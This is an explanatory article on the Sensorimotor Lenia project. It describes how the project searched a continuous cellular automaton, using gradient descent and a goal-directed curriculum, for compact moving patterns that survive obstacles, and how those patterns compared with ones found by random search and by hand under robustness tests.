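# Sensorimotor Lenia: searching a continuous cellular automaton for patterns that move and survive obstacles

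## Lenia and the problem of fragile moving patterns

Sensorimotor Lenia is a research project in artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in computer simulations and other artificial systems. The project studies compact patterns in Lenia, a simulated world on a grid. Gautier Hamon, Mayalen Etcheverry, Bert Wang-Chak Chan, Clément Moulin-Frier and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a team centred on the French research institute Inria, used machine learning to look for rules under which such patterns form, travel across the grid and recover after running into obstacles. Every cell of the grid follows the same local rule, and the patterns and their movements result from the cells acting together, without anyone programming the movements directly.

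### Cellular automata and the glider

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update their states by the same rule, each from the states of its neighbours. The most famous is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which became widely known in 1970. Its cells are either dead or alive, and each has eight neighbours. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive at the next step, and a live cell with two or three stays alive. All other cells are dead at the next step.

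Some arrangements of live cells persist under this rule, and a few of them travel. The glider has five live cells, and every four steps it returns to its original arrangement, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells themselves stay in place, and the arrangement shifts because cells come alive on its leading side and die on its trailing side. Researchers call a compact pattern that keeps its form over time a soliton, and the glider is a moving soliton.

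*Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025) cites a few studies that enumerated every disturbance a pattern can receive from its immediate surroundings. These studies suggest that glider-like patterns are typically quite fragile, for instance when they collide with other patterns.

### One update in Lenia

*Lenia* (Chan, 2019) introduced a family of cellular automata that replaces the discrete quantities of the Game of Life with continuous ones (the name comes from the Latin *lenis*, "smooth"). A cell's state can be any number between 0 and 1, its neighbourhood is a disc many cells across, and time advances in small increments. Each cell updates as follows.

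1. The rule takes a weighted sum of the states around the cell. The weighting is the kernel. In the simplest case it has the shape of a ring: zero at the cell itself, highest halfway out, and zero again at the edge of the disc. The weights add up to 1, so the sum also lies between 0 and 1.
2. A growth function turns this sum, x, into a growth value between −1 and +1. The usual choice is G(x) = 2exp(−(x−μ)²/(2σ²)) − 1. Growth is greatest when x equals μ, and σ sets how quickly it falls away on either side.
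3. The rule multiplies the growth value by the time step, adds the product to the cell's state, and clips the result, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

Every cell does this at once, and then the whole grid does it again. Take a cell with state 0.5, with μ = 0.15, σ = 0.015 and a time step of 0.1. The outcome depends only on what the kernel picks up around it:

| Weighted sum | Growth | New state |
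|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.13 | −0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.15 | +1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | −0.99 | 0.40 |

With these values, growth is positive only for sums between about 0.132 and 0.168. A cell declines if its neighbourhood is too empty or too full, much as in the Game of Life. Cells in empty space have a sum of 0 and the strongest possible decay, but clipping keeps their values at 0, so empty space stays empty until some mass comes near.

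Chan recovers Conway's Game of Life exactly as a special case of Lenia by shrinking the neighbourhood to the adjacent cells, setting the time step to 1, giving the central cell half the weight of a neighbour, and using a growth function that is +1 for sums between 0.28 and 0.42 and −1 elsewhere. A dead cell with three live neighbours then has a sum of 3/8.5, or about 0.35, and comes alive. A dead cell with two live neighbours has a sum of about 0.24 and stays dead.

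In the Game of Life, the rule is fixed and people search for starting states. In Lenia, they can also choose the kernel and the growth function, so they have to find a rule and a starting state that work together. Hamon and colleagues note that random rules rarely produce compact patterns, and produce moving ones even less often.

### Why moving patterns break

A moving soliton has to add mass in front and lose it behind at matching rates. If it grows faster than it decays, it swells and may spread over the whole grid, and if it decays faster, it shrinks to nothing. Researchers in this field count both outcomes as death, under names such as explosion and collapse. Both rates come from applying the same kernel and growth function to the mass present, so they can't be adjusted separately.

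The numbers above show why a collision is dangerous. Suppose an obstacle destroys part of a pattern's front edge and lowers the weighted sum of nearby cells by 0.02. A cell whose sum falls from 0.14 to 0.12 goes from growth of about +0.60 to about −0.73. In a crowded part of the pattern, a cell whose sum falls from 0.18 to 0.16 goes from about −0.73 to about +0.60. A modest loss of mass can therefore cause decay in one place and growth in another, across a region as wide as the kernel. The pattern survives only if its rule returns the deformed mass to a travelling shape, which the definition of a moving soliton does not guarantee.

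The standard example is Orbium, Lenia's counterpart to the glider. It is a round disc with a stalk through the middle that glides in a straight line. It exists around μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.016, with a time step of 0.1 and a single ring-shaped kernel. Left alone, it is very stable, though Chan cautions that one can never be entirely sure it will not eventually die out. It also tolerates some disturbance. When Chan reduced an Orbium from a kernel radius of 185 cells to 15 and then enlarged it again, the coarsened pattern recovered its smooth form.

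Collisions are less predictable. When Chan ran Orbium patterns into one another from different positions and angles, the results fell into seven types. When both patterns survived, they veered apart, one turned back, or they settled into parallel travel. In other collisions, only one survived, or the two fused into a larger pattern. In the rest, both evaporated, or the combined mass exploded. Chan does not report how often each type occurred, and describes Lenia patterns in general as resilient.

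Members of the later project were more critical of Orbium. An early undated draft, *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata*, calls it "not very robust" to collisions with its own kind or with walls, though it acknowledges that a single-kernel pattern is a simple case. Patterns with several kernels seemed to do better. One withstood walls, but only when the simulation ran in smaller time steps, and it moved erratically. Hamon and colleagues write that moving patterns from the earlier Lenia collections, stable when undisturbed, often die when they hit the obstacles built for the project. These accounts are compatible with Chan's, because an Orbium can survive many encounters and still be unreliable. A wall is also a harsher test than a second Orbium, since it destroys any mass that enters it and never gives way.

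### Earlier searches in Lenia

Chan's first paper on Lenia catalogued more than 400 "species" in 18 families, most of them found with human help. The main method was interactive evolutionary computation, in which a program provides ways to vary patterns and a person chooses which to keep. Chan scattered random patches on the grid and isolated anything that looked alive, changed the parameters of known patterns to see whether they would turn into something else, and edited patterns by hand, for example by flipping one side, then adjusted the parameters to stabilise them. Chan selected patterns for survival, long-term stability, novelty and aesthetic appeal. A fully automatic program also searched outward through the parameter space from a known pattern and recorded whatever survived, but Chan judged this ineffective without machine pattern recognition and named curiosity-driven algorithms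 as a promising direction.

Researchers at Inria took that direction almost at once. In *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems*, Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer (2019) borrowed a method from robotics called the intrinsically motivated goal exploration process, or IMGEP. The robots set themselves goals, such as positions for an arm to reach, and learned from the results. In Lenia, a goal was a point in a space of pattern features. The program picked a goal, found the past run whose outcome was closest to it, randomly altered that run's settings, ran Lenia again, and stored the result.

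Reinke and colleagues made this practical in two further ways. A 256 × 256 grid filled with random values looks like white noise, and most such starts lead to patterns that spread over the whole grid. The researchers instead used small networks to generate smooth, structured starting images, and let the search vary the networks. They also had a neural network learn the feature space from the patterns as the search found them, so no expert had to say in advance which features mattered. By their measure of diversity, this search did as well as one whose feature space came from a database of patterns picked by human experts.

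In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020), Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer questioned how such searches measure variety. They ran the same kind of search with five different feature spaces, repeating each search ten times with 5,000 runs each time. Each search found great variety in its own space but little in the others. To address this, they built a system that creates a branching set of feature spaces and that a user can steer with a little feedback.

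Both studies focused on variety of form. Etcheverry and colleagues explain that each run stopped after 200 steps and the search considered only the final state, which left out dynamical traits. An image of the last step alone does not show whether a pattern crossed the grid or stayed still. The goals did not include travelling, and the grid contained no obstacles. *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata* reports that the automated searches found few moving patterns. This would be expected if moving patterns are rare and nothing in the search favours them. People searching by hand had favoured moving patterns, but had not systematically tested what the patterns could withstand.

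Researchers have since tried other approaches to automated search in Lenia. In *Toward Artificial Open-Ended Evolution within Lenia using Quality-Diversity*, Faldor and Cully (2024) evolved large populations in which each pattern competes within its own niche. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) builds on their software.

### Gradient descent through a simulation

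The searches at Inria improved on old results by changing them at random and checking what happened. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, calculates the changes instead. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outcome of a run is from the desired outcome. A program could change each parameter in turn and rerun the simulation to see whether the loss falls, but with many parameters this takes many runs. If every step of the simulation is a smooth formula, the program can use calculus to get the same information with much less computation. It runs the simulation forwards once, then works backwards from the last step to the first, computing at each step how much a slight change in the inputs would have changed the output. This gives the slope of the loss for every parameter. The program then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the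 loss and repeats the procedure.

For the single cell above, with a weighted sum of 0.17, raising μ from 0.150 to 0.151 raises growth from about −0.18 to −0.10 and the new state from 0.482 to 0.490. If the desired final picture has more mass at that spot, this cell's contribution to the slope points towards a higher μ. The same μ applies to every cell at every step, so the program adds up all these effects before changing μ.

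The gradient calculation fails in the Game of Life because each cell either flips or does not, and a slight change to the rule usually alters nothing. Lenia is smooth except for the clipping. When clipping holds a cell at 0 or 1, a tiny change in μ does not move it, so the slope through that cell is zero. *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata* reports that the gradient does not get through many clipped steps, so training works only over short runs and with targets close to where the pattern already ends up. Lenia is also chaotic, so a small change in parameters can completely upset the balance between growth and decay.

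There was still good reason to think the approach could work. *Thread* (2020), a series of articles in the online journal Distill, was about designing self-organizing systems by this kind of optimisation. In its best-known article, on growing neural cellular automata, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues gave every cell the same small neural network as its rule, and trained that network by gradient descent until a single starting cell grew into a chosen picture. Patterns trained only to grow tended to fall apart later. When the training also started from damaged pictures, the patterns became stable and could regrow missing parts. This result is relevant to fragile solitons because it suggests that training with damage can produce a rule that repairs patterns. But those pictures stayed in place, whereas a moving pattern constantly rebuilds itself and has to repair damage while it does so.

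### The question and the versions of the project

Hamon and colleagues ask whether one can find rules and starting states in Lenia from which a compact pattern forms, holds together and moves among obstacles, even though the grid starts with no body, sensor or controller. They call such a pattern a sensorimotor agent. To search for these agents, they combine gradient descent with goal-directed search and place obstacles at random during the search.

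The project first appeared as a web article, *Learning Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2022), which the team deposited in the French archive HAL on 10 January 2022. A preprint with a long technical appendix, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024), followed in February 2024. *Science Advances* published the final version on 31 October 2025. The preprint and the journal paper describe the same search, but the journal paper uses the word "agent" more carefully. It replaces the preprint's term "empirical agency test", used for patterns that hold together, with "stable soliton filter", and reserves "sensorimotor agent" for patterns that also move and survive the obstacles.

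## Building the world and running the search

### Kernels that gradient descent can adjust

Gradient descent can only improve a rule through parameters that change the outcome smoothly, and those of Chan's original kernels don't. These kernels consist of concentric rings at fixed positions, and a list of heights sets the number of rings and the strength of each. *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata* explains that a ring with height 0 has no effect on the outcome, so its slope is zero and training can never bring it into use. A ring with a small positive height can also drop below 0 in a single training step, which removes the ring and abruptly changes the kernel.

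Hamon and colleagues therefore built each kernel from three bumps that can slide, widen and grow. At distance x from the cell, the weight is

K(x) = Σ bᵢ exp(−(x/(rR) − aᵢ)² / (2wᵢ²)), summed over the three bumps,

where aᵢ is a bump's position, wᵢ its width and bᵢ its height. R is a radius that all the kernels share, and r shrinks it for one particular kernel. Bumps can overlap, and a bump whose height falls to 0 fades out gradually, so training can change the number of bumps as well as their shape. The weight still depends only on distance. The rule therefore has no built-in left or right, and a pattern's direction of travel has to come from its own lopsided shape.

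Each world uses ten rules at once, each pairing one kernel with one growth function. A rule has 13 parameters: nine for the bumps, the relative radius r, the growth function's μ and σ, and a strength h. A cell's total growth is the sum of the ten growth values, each weighted by its rule's strength. Adding R and T, where 1/T is the time step, brings the total to 132 parameters. The search draws R between 15 and 40 cells and T between 1 and 10. Both are whole numbers, so gradient descent cannot change them by tiny amounts and does not optimize them.

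That leaves 130 rule parameters to optimise. The program also optimises the starting state, a patch of 40 × 40 cells, each with a value from 0 to 1. In total, training adjusts 1,730 numbers.

### Obstacles as a second channel

Obstacles have to disturb a pattern in a controlled way, which is difficult in a grid where everything keeps changing. In earlier Lenia experiments, patterns usually ran into other patterns on the same grid. According to *Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata*, a pattern's kernels can detect these other patterns from some distance, so it can change course without touching them.

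The project separates the two with channels, which are grids laid over one another. One channel holds the pattern and the other holds the obstacles. A single hand-written rule connects them. Its kernel has a radius of only 4 cells, and its growth function is

G(x) = −10 × clip(x − 10⁻⁸, 0, 1).

Growth is 0 where the kernel covers no obstacle and −10 where an obstacle fills the kernel. The smallest time step the project allows is 0.1, so a growth of −10 lowers a cell's state by at least 1 per update, enough on its own to empty a full cell. Because obstacles act through an ordinary local rule, the world is still a cellular automaton.

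No rule lets a pattern change an obstacle. The ten learned rules compute their sums from the pattern's channel alone, so an obstacle can affect a pattern only by destroying some of its mass. Losing that mass changes the weighted sums for cells up to a kernel's radius away, and any turn or recovery must result from those changes. Hamon and colleagues compare this to touch rather than sight or smell.

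### A target picture as the loss

A rollout is one run of the simulation from a starting state, and it lasts 50 steps during training. At the end, the program compares the pattern's channel with a target image by averaging the squared differences over all cells. The target image is an empty grid with a small disk at the goal. Its value is 0.9 within radius 5 of the disk's center and 0.135 from there out to radius 10.

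*Learning Sensorimotor Capabilities in Cellular Automata* explains that a target picture gives training more information than a reward for how far the pattern's centre of mass has moved, because the picture supplies an error for every cell. The team's first target was a plain disk. They noticed that the robust patterns tended to have a dense core and a shallow envelope, and changed the target to match. They kept its values below 1 because clipping blocks the gradient in saturated cells.

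The formula makes it possible to work out roughly what different outcomes cost. The figures below are total squared errors on the 256 × 256 grid, before averaging:

| State at step 50 | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Exact match with the target | 0 |
| Empty grid (collapse) | about 70 |
| Right shape, but no overlap with the disk | about 140 |
| Every cell at 1 (complete explosion) | about 65,400 |

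Explosion produces by far the highest loss because every cell outside the disk adds to the error. Collapse produces a lower loss but still leaves the whole disk unfilled. The loss gets close to 0 only when the pattern is compact and in the right place.

In the third row of the table, a well-formed pattern that misses the disk completely has a higher loss than no pattern at all, so training can lower the loss by shrinking the pattern. No gradient counteracts this, because clipping holds the empty cells inside the disk at 0, where the slope is zero. If the pattern already covers part of the disk, some of its cells there have intermediate values, and the gradient favours adding mass on that side. Hamon and colleagues state that useful gradients require the pattern to overlap the disk. According to the early draft, wide kernels help because they produce larger patterns, which reach the disk from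 further away.

The loss depends only on the last state, so it does not prescribe how the pattern gets there. The target has some influence on the pattern's form, but half-circle and star targets still produced roundish patterns. A target of two slightly overlapping disks produced what looked like two round bodies stuck together. They usually stayed together through collisions with obstacles, although they began to explode at the end of one recording.

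### The search loop

A goal far across the grid gives no usable gradient at first, so the program uses a curriculum, which orders goals from easy to hard based on what the search can already do. Once training has produced a pattern that moves a little, the program sets a goal slightly farther away and starts the next round of training from that pattern's rule.

Reinke and colleagues had already applied a goal-directed search to Lenia that set goals and reused old results. In Hamon and colleagues' version, a goal is the grid position that the pattern's centre of mass should reach by step 50.

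A run begins with 40 random combinations of a rule and a starting patch. The program tests each combination and stores it in a history, along with the position its pattern reached. It then repeats the following round 120 times.

1. **Choose a goal.** The early goals follow a fixed sequence, and later ones are partly random.
2. **Pick a starting point from the history.** The program takes the stored result that came closest to the goal, passing over results that seem likely to collapse or explode.
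3. **Optimise.** In one round out of five, the program takes 125 gradient steps from that starting point. In the other four, it first mutates the stored parameters at random and then takes 15 gradient steps. Every gradient step uses a new rollout with eight obstacles, disks of radius 10, placed at random in the right half of the grid.
4. **Test.** The program runs the result on 20 random obstacle layouts and averages the positions it reaches.
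5. **Store.** The final parameters and the average position go into the history. The program discards all intermediate versions.

With the 40 random starts, a run therefore yields 160 combinations of rule and patch.

Step 2 must recognise unsound patterns, because gradient descent rarely repairs a collapsing one. The program moves the target disk to the pattern's centre of mass and measures the difference again, which gives a score for shape regardless of position. It excludes results that score above 0.11. Among the rest, it treats 0.065 as ideal and counts any deviation from this as extra distance from the goal. The program can therefore choose a sound pattern over a less sound one that came slightly closer to the goal.

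Obstacle positions change at every gradient step so that training doesn't fit a rule to one layout. The test in step 4 uses an average because a single lucky layout could make a fragile pattern seem to have gone far.

The mutations are meant to get the search out of dead ends. According to the early draft, training in some runs could not get patterns past the obstacles and drifted towards explosion or collapse, and a random change sometimes let the search progress. But mutated patterns are usually worse than the originals. Many are slower and end up far from the goal, where the gradient is little use, so the team used fewer gradient steps on them. The program also redraws a mutation until the pattern survives 50 steps without obviously collapsing or exploding.

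### The opening curriculum in numbers

The program measures goals in units of the grid's width, with 0 in the middle and −0.5 and +0.5 at the edges. The grid is 256 cells wide, and the starting patch is centred at x = 56. The first eight goals lie on a straight line to the right of the patch, from −0.19 to +0.23 in steps of 0.06, or about 15 cells. The speeds below assume the pattern's mass starts at the centre of the patch.

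| Goal | Position | Distance from start (cells) | Average speed needed (cells per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | 23 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 39 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 54 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 69 | 1.4 |
| 5 | +0.05 | 85 | 1.7 |
| 6 | +0.11 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 7 | +0.17 | 116 | 2.3 |
| 8 | +0.23 | 131 | 2.6 |

Because every rollout lasts 50 steps, a pattern must move faster to reach a more distant goal. Reaching the eighth goal takes more than five times the speed needed for the first. The spacing also helps gradient descent. The target disk is 20 cells across and each goal is 15 cells beyond the last, so a pattern that has reached one goal already touches the edge of the next disk.

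Obstacles begin at 0, so the first four goals train movement in open space and the remaining four among obstacles. The number of obstacles doesn't change, but a pattern that travels deeper into the right half is more likely to hit one. By a rough calculation, a pattern as wide as the target disk moving in a straight line has about a one-in-four chance of touching an obstacle on the way to the fifth goal and a slightly better than even chance on the way to the eighth. A pattern that loses mass on the way must still be in good shape at step 50, so training favours rules under which it recovers quickly.

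A run may not reach every goal in this schedule. If a pattern fails to reach the fifth goal, the program still sets the sixth, starting from the stored result that came closest.

### Choices made by hand

After the first eight rounds, the program proposes goals at random. One in five lies 5 to 15 cells beyond the best position so far, with a small shift up or down. The rest lie in the obstacle half of the grid, mostly around its middle. The program accepts a proposal only if at least one stored result is close to it and no more than two are very close. This filter adapts the curriculum to each run. While no pattern has entered the obstacle half, distant proposals fail the test, so the search advances in small steps. Once patterns have got further, the program can accept goals across a wider area.

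Hamon and colleagues say they engineered this scheme to save computation, and they expect much simpler ones to work with more computation. They say the same about dividing the strength h of every rule by three in the 40 random starts. Weaker rules change the grid more slowly, so a random pattern is more likely to last 50 steps without exploding or vanishing, and the search needs fewer attempts to find a pattern it can improve.

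Bad early rounds can affect the whole run, because the program builds on the stored result nearest to each goal. Once one pattern has moved further than the rest, most later patterns descend from it, even if its rule is a poor basis for movement. The program therefore checks the loss on the first three goals, which are all well short of the obstacles. If any of the three losses is above a threshold, it discards the entire history and begins again with 40 new random starts.

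The early draft acknowledges that this doesn't always help. Some runs passed the check and still got stuck just inside the obstacle area.

The search is automatic once it starts, but people chose the target's shape, the obstacles, the direction of travel and the pace of the opening goals. These choices also limit the "diversity search" to goals that differ only in position, whereas the earlier searches in Lenia looked for variety of form. According to the draft, patterns optimised for the same kind of target usually turn out quite similar, though separate runs seemed to produce different shapes and different ways of dealing with obstacles. The goals could also have included shape, but by the draft's account, training towards a shape would interfere with training towards a position, because a small change of form easily stops a pattern from moving.

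Variety of position is still useful to the search. Hamon and colleagues traced the ancestry of every result in one run and found that the line of descent of the pattern that travelled furthest wandered across the grid instead of following a straight sequence of ever more distant goals. They take this as a sign that results from other goals served as stepping stones, and that gradient descent alone would have had difficulty finding the pattern.

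### What one run costs

A run takes 11,700 rollouts on average. Hamon and colleagues report only this total, but the stated settings account for most of it:

| Use | Calculation | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the 40 random starts | 40 × 20 | 800 |
| Gradient steps without mutation | 24 rounds × 125 | 3,000 |
| Gradient steps after mutation | 96 rounds × 15 | 1,440 |
| Testing the result of each round | 120 × 20 | 2,400 |
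| Remainder, mainly restarts and redrawn mutations | 11,700 − 7,640 | 4,060 |

Gradient descent itself thus uses 4,440 rollouts, less than two-fifths of the total. The remainder varies from run to run, mainly because of restarts, according to Hamon and colleagues. An abandoned start uses 800 rollouts for the initial tests plus up to three rounds of training, or roughly 850 to 1,000 in all. The remainder would cover four or five abandoned starts per run, but redrawn mutations also use some of it, so the true average is probably somewhat lower. The team includes these failed starts in the method's total and gives random search the same number of rollouts.

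## Testing the patterns: yields, comparisons and limits

Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 combinations of a rule and a starting patch. Each rollout during the search lasted at most 50 steps, so the search results could include a pattern that would have vanished at step 60. Hamon and colleagues reran every combination for much longer and ran the same tests on patterns from random search and from Chan's collections.

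### Filters for stability and movement

A first rollout of 500 steps removes the obvious failures. The pattern's mass, meaning the sum of all its cell states, must end above 0 and below 6,400. The remaining patterns then run for 2,000 steps on a grid without obstacles, and must meet three conditions:

- The mass at the last step is again between 0 and 6,400.
- The average mass over the first 500 steps and the average over the last 500 differ by no more than a factor of two.
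- The mass forms one body. Two blobs count as one body if the gap between them is smaller than the radius of the widest kernel, because they can then still influence each other.

These limits are generous. A mass of 6,400 is about a tenth of what the grid can hold, and more than 60 times the mass of the target disk in training. Hamon and colleagues call the mass limits arbitrary, and point out that no finite test can show a pattern is stable forever. There is also no agreed definition to check the filter against. Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, list the question of what exactly a soliton is among Lenia's fundamental open problems. Different thresholds would give different totals, although the same thresholds apply to all the methods.

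The movement filter uses the same rollout. A pattern passes if its centre of mass gets more than 100 cells from its starting position at any point in the first 1,000 steps. A pattern travelling in a straight line needs to average just over 0.1 cells per step, about a fifth of the speed that the first training goal required, but one that circles tightly fails at any speed.

### The basic obstacle test

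The program then tests each moving soliton in 50 rollouts of 2,000 steps, each with 24 obstacles of radius 10. In training, obstacles appeared only in the right half of the grid, but here they can be anywhere except within 10 cells of the starting pattern. The program places 23 at random and the last where the pattern was at step 1,000 of a run without obstacles, so that the pattern can't pass the test by happening to miss every obstacle.

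Robustness is the share of the 50 rollouts in which the pattern still passes the stable-soliton filter at the end. To count as a sensorimotor agent, a pattern must have a robustness of at least 0.95, which means surviving at least 48 rollouts.

The score has two weaknesses. It doesn't require the pattern to keep moving, so one that gets stuck against an obstacle but holds its shape counts as a survivor. And a slow pattern covers less ground in 2,000 steps, so it has fewer collisions to survive. Hamon and colleagues therefore also measure speed among obstacles. They track how far the centre of mass travels over windows of 25 steps and average this over the 50 rollouts, counting the speed as 0 in any rollout the pattern does not survive.

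### Yields from ten runs

Random search used each of its rollouts to try a new random combination.

| | Goal-directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Combinations produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Stable solitons | 555 | about 1,200 |
| Moving solitons | 486 | 30 |
| Moving solitons with robustness of at least 0.95 | 261 | 20 |

Random search found about twice as many stable solitons as the goal-directed search, but nearly all of them stayed in place. The goal-directed search was better at finding solitons that move.

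Nearly a third of the goal-directed search's outputs are moving solitons, compared with about one in 3,900 random trials. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the goal-directed search took 117,000 rollouts to produce its 1,600 outputs. Per rollout, it found about 16 times as many moving solitons as random search and 13 times as many robust ones.

The second ratio is lower because 54% of the goal-directed patterns passed the obstacle test, compared with 67% of those from random search. Random search produced only 30 moving solitons, so this difference could be due to chance. It could also come from speed, since most of the patterns from random search are slow. All 91 patterns that averaged more than one cell per step among obstacles came from the goal-directed search.

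The totals also hide large differences between runs:

| Run | Moving solitons | Robust | Top speed, open grid | Top speed among obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 94 | 92 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 93 | 91 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 52 | 38 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 54 | 26 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 44 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 54 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 30 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
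| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Runs 9 and 0 produced 183 of the 261 robust patterns, while the six least productive runs together produced 14. Hamon and colleagues emphasise that nine of the ten runs found at least one sensorimotor agent, but two of those nine found exactly one. Runs 6, 7 and 8 produced patterns that were fast on an open grid but seldom robust among obstacles, which suggests that movement was easier to learn than robustness.

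Many of the 92 robust patterns from run 9 are probably variants of one another, because most later patterns in a run descend from a few earlier ones, whereas the 30 moving solitons from random search came from independent draws. The 16-fold advantage is therefore in the number of working patterns, and the advantage in distinct kinds of pattern is likely to be smaller.

### Equal rollouts and unequal conditions

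For the same number of rollouts, the goal-directed search uses more computation than the other method, because about 4,440 of its 11,700 rollouts also need a backward pass to calculate the gradient. If a rollout with a backward pass takes three times as much computation as one without, the goal-directed search uses about 1.8 times as much in total, and its 16-fold advantage in moving solitons falls to about ninefold for equal computation.

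However, random search left far more candidates to check. The first filter alone runs each of the 117,000 candidates for 500 steps, more than 58 million simulated steps in total. The goal-directed search took about 6 million steps in its rollouts, and the first check of its outputs took less than 1 million. Hamon and colleagues count these checks as evaluation and leave them out of the search budget, which favours random search.

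Hamon and colleagues also weakened the rules in the goal-directed search's random starts, while random search drew rule strengths from the full range. Weaker rules might have raised random search's yield, but the published results don't show by how much. A random search with weakened rules would have been a better baseline and easy to run.

### The ten best patterns from each method

For a closer comparison, Hamon and colleagues considered only patterns with a robustness above 0.95 and took the ten from each source that moved fastest among obstacles. They then varied the conditions and ran each pattern ten times under each condition, for 2,000 steps per run. The figures below the first row are average survival rates.

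| | Goal-directed | Random | Hand-found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed among obstacles (cells per step) | 1.94 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 48 static obstacles | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Obstacles moving at speed 1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Obstacles moving at speed 2 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Obstacles moving at speed 3 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Pattern shrunk to 0.15 of its size | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Strongest noise in the starting patch | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
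| Noise in every cell's updates | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

The three groups survived static obstacles at similar rates, even with twice the usual number, partly because every pattern in the table had already passed a test with static obstacles. In the hardest static condition, with 150 small obstacles of radius 4, the hand-found patterns did slightly better than the goal-directed ones (0.95 against 0.90). The goal-directed patterns were faster, though, so they probably ran into several times as many obstacles. At 1.94 cells per step, a pattern travels almost 3,900 cells in one test, compared with fewer than 700 at 0.34.

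Being slow doesn't protect a pattern from moving obstacles, which can reach it wherever it is. The goal-directed patterns do far better in these tests, although most of them also die once obstacles move at 3 cells per step. None of them had encountered a moving obstacle during the search. Hamon and colleagues suggest that training for both speed and survival favoured patterns that recover quickly, which would help when collisions are more frequent.

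Choosing the ten best patterns favours the goal-directed search, because its ten come from 261 robust patterns, while random search produced only 20. Only runs 5 and 9 produced patterns much faster than 1.5 cells per step among obstacles, so nearly all of the goal-directed ten must come from those two runs. The 91 patterns with speeds above 1, a broader sample, survived obstacles moving at speed 1 in 81% of rollouts, at speed 2 in 34% and at speed 3 in 12%. These rates are well below those of the ten best, but at speeds 1 and 2 they are clearly above those of the best patterns from random search.

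The comparison with hand-found patterns is harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many rollouts it took to build Chan's collections, and the people who built them were not looking for patterns that survive walls. Hamon and colleagues kept Chan's original kernels for the hand-found patterns and left out those with several channels or with a starting state too large for the grid. The search used ten kernels, but some of the hand-found patterns they tested come from systems with a different number.

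Measured speed also depends on a rule's time step, because Hamon and colleagues count cells per step. With a time step of 0.1, as in Orbium, a pattern changes about a tenth as much per update as it would with a time step of 1. It therefore moves fewer cells per step and has less time to recover before an obstacle moving at one cell per step passes through it. The search allowed time steps from 0.1 to 1 and rewarded distance covered in 50 steps, which favours longer time steps. If most of the hand-found patterns use short time steps, their lower speed and worse results against moving obstacles are partly due to the units. A fairer test would scale the obstacle speed to each rule's time step.

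### Changes of scale, noise and irregular updates

To change a pattern's size, Hamon and colleagues multiplied the kernel radius by a factor and resized the starting patch to match. The smallest factor, 0.15, shrinks a radius of 15 to 40 cells to about 2 to 6. The average and spread of the results show that nine of the ten goal-directed patterns survived every rollout at this size and the tenth survived none. All ten hand-found patterns died at this size. Both groups had perfect scores at the other four factors, from 0.65 to 2.15. Random search did worse throughout, losing three of its ten patterns even at a factor of 1.15. Its starting patches are random noise, which resizing smooths into something quite different, so these losses may be due more to the altered starting patch than to the rule.

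Adding noise to the starting patch shows more clearly how much of the result comes from the rule itself. In the strongest version, Hamon and colleagues added random values with a spread of 4.5 to cells whose normal range is 0 to 1. Clipping the values back to that range left most cells at 0 or 1 and little of the trained patch intact. The goal-directed patterns still formed and survived in 94% of rollouts. The researchers conclude that the final form is a strong attractor, a state that many different starts converge to. But a small disk, or one without any asymmetry, often dies out.

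Irregular updates were an easy test. Instead of updating together, each cell updated with a fixed probability at every step, as low as 0.2, or sometimes updated twice. Patterns found by goal-directed search or by hand survived every rollout in all versions of the test, and those found by random search had losses in only one. This is partly to be expected, because a cell that updates a fifth of the time changes, on average, as if its time step were five times shorter. Hamon and colleagues observed that the patterns looked much the same but moved more slowly.

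Noise in the updates is the test on which the hand-found patterns did better. When every cell received random noise at every step up to step 1,900, followed by 100 noise-free steps for recovery, they survived in 70% of rollouts, against 32% for the ten goal-directed patterns. Seven hand-found patterns survived every time and three never did. The goal-directed patterns coped well when only some of the cells received noise. They survived in 90% of rollouts with noise in 60% of the cells, against 77% for the hand-found patterns, but their survival dropped steeply when more cells received noise.

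The time step may also explain part of this result. The program adds noise to the growth value before multiplying by the time step, so a rule with a time step of 0.1 receives a tenth as much noise per update as a rule with a time step of 1. Short time steps would then protect the hand-found patterns from noise but put them at a disadvantage against moving obstacles.

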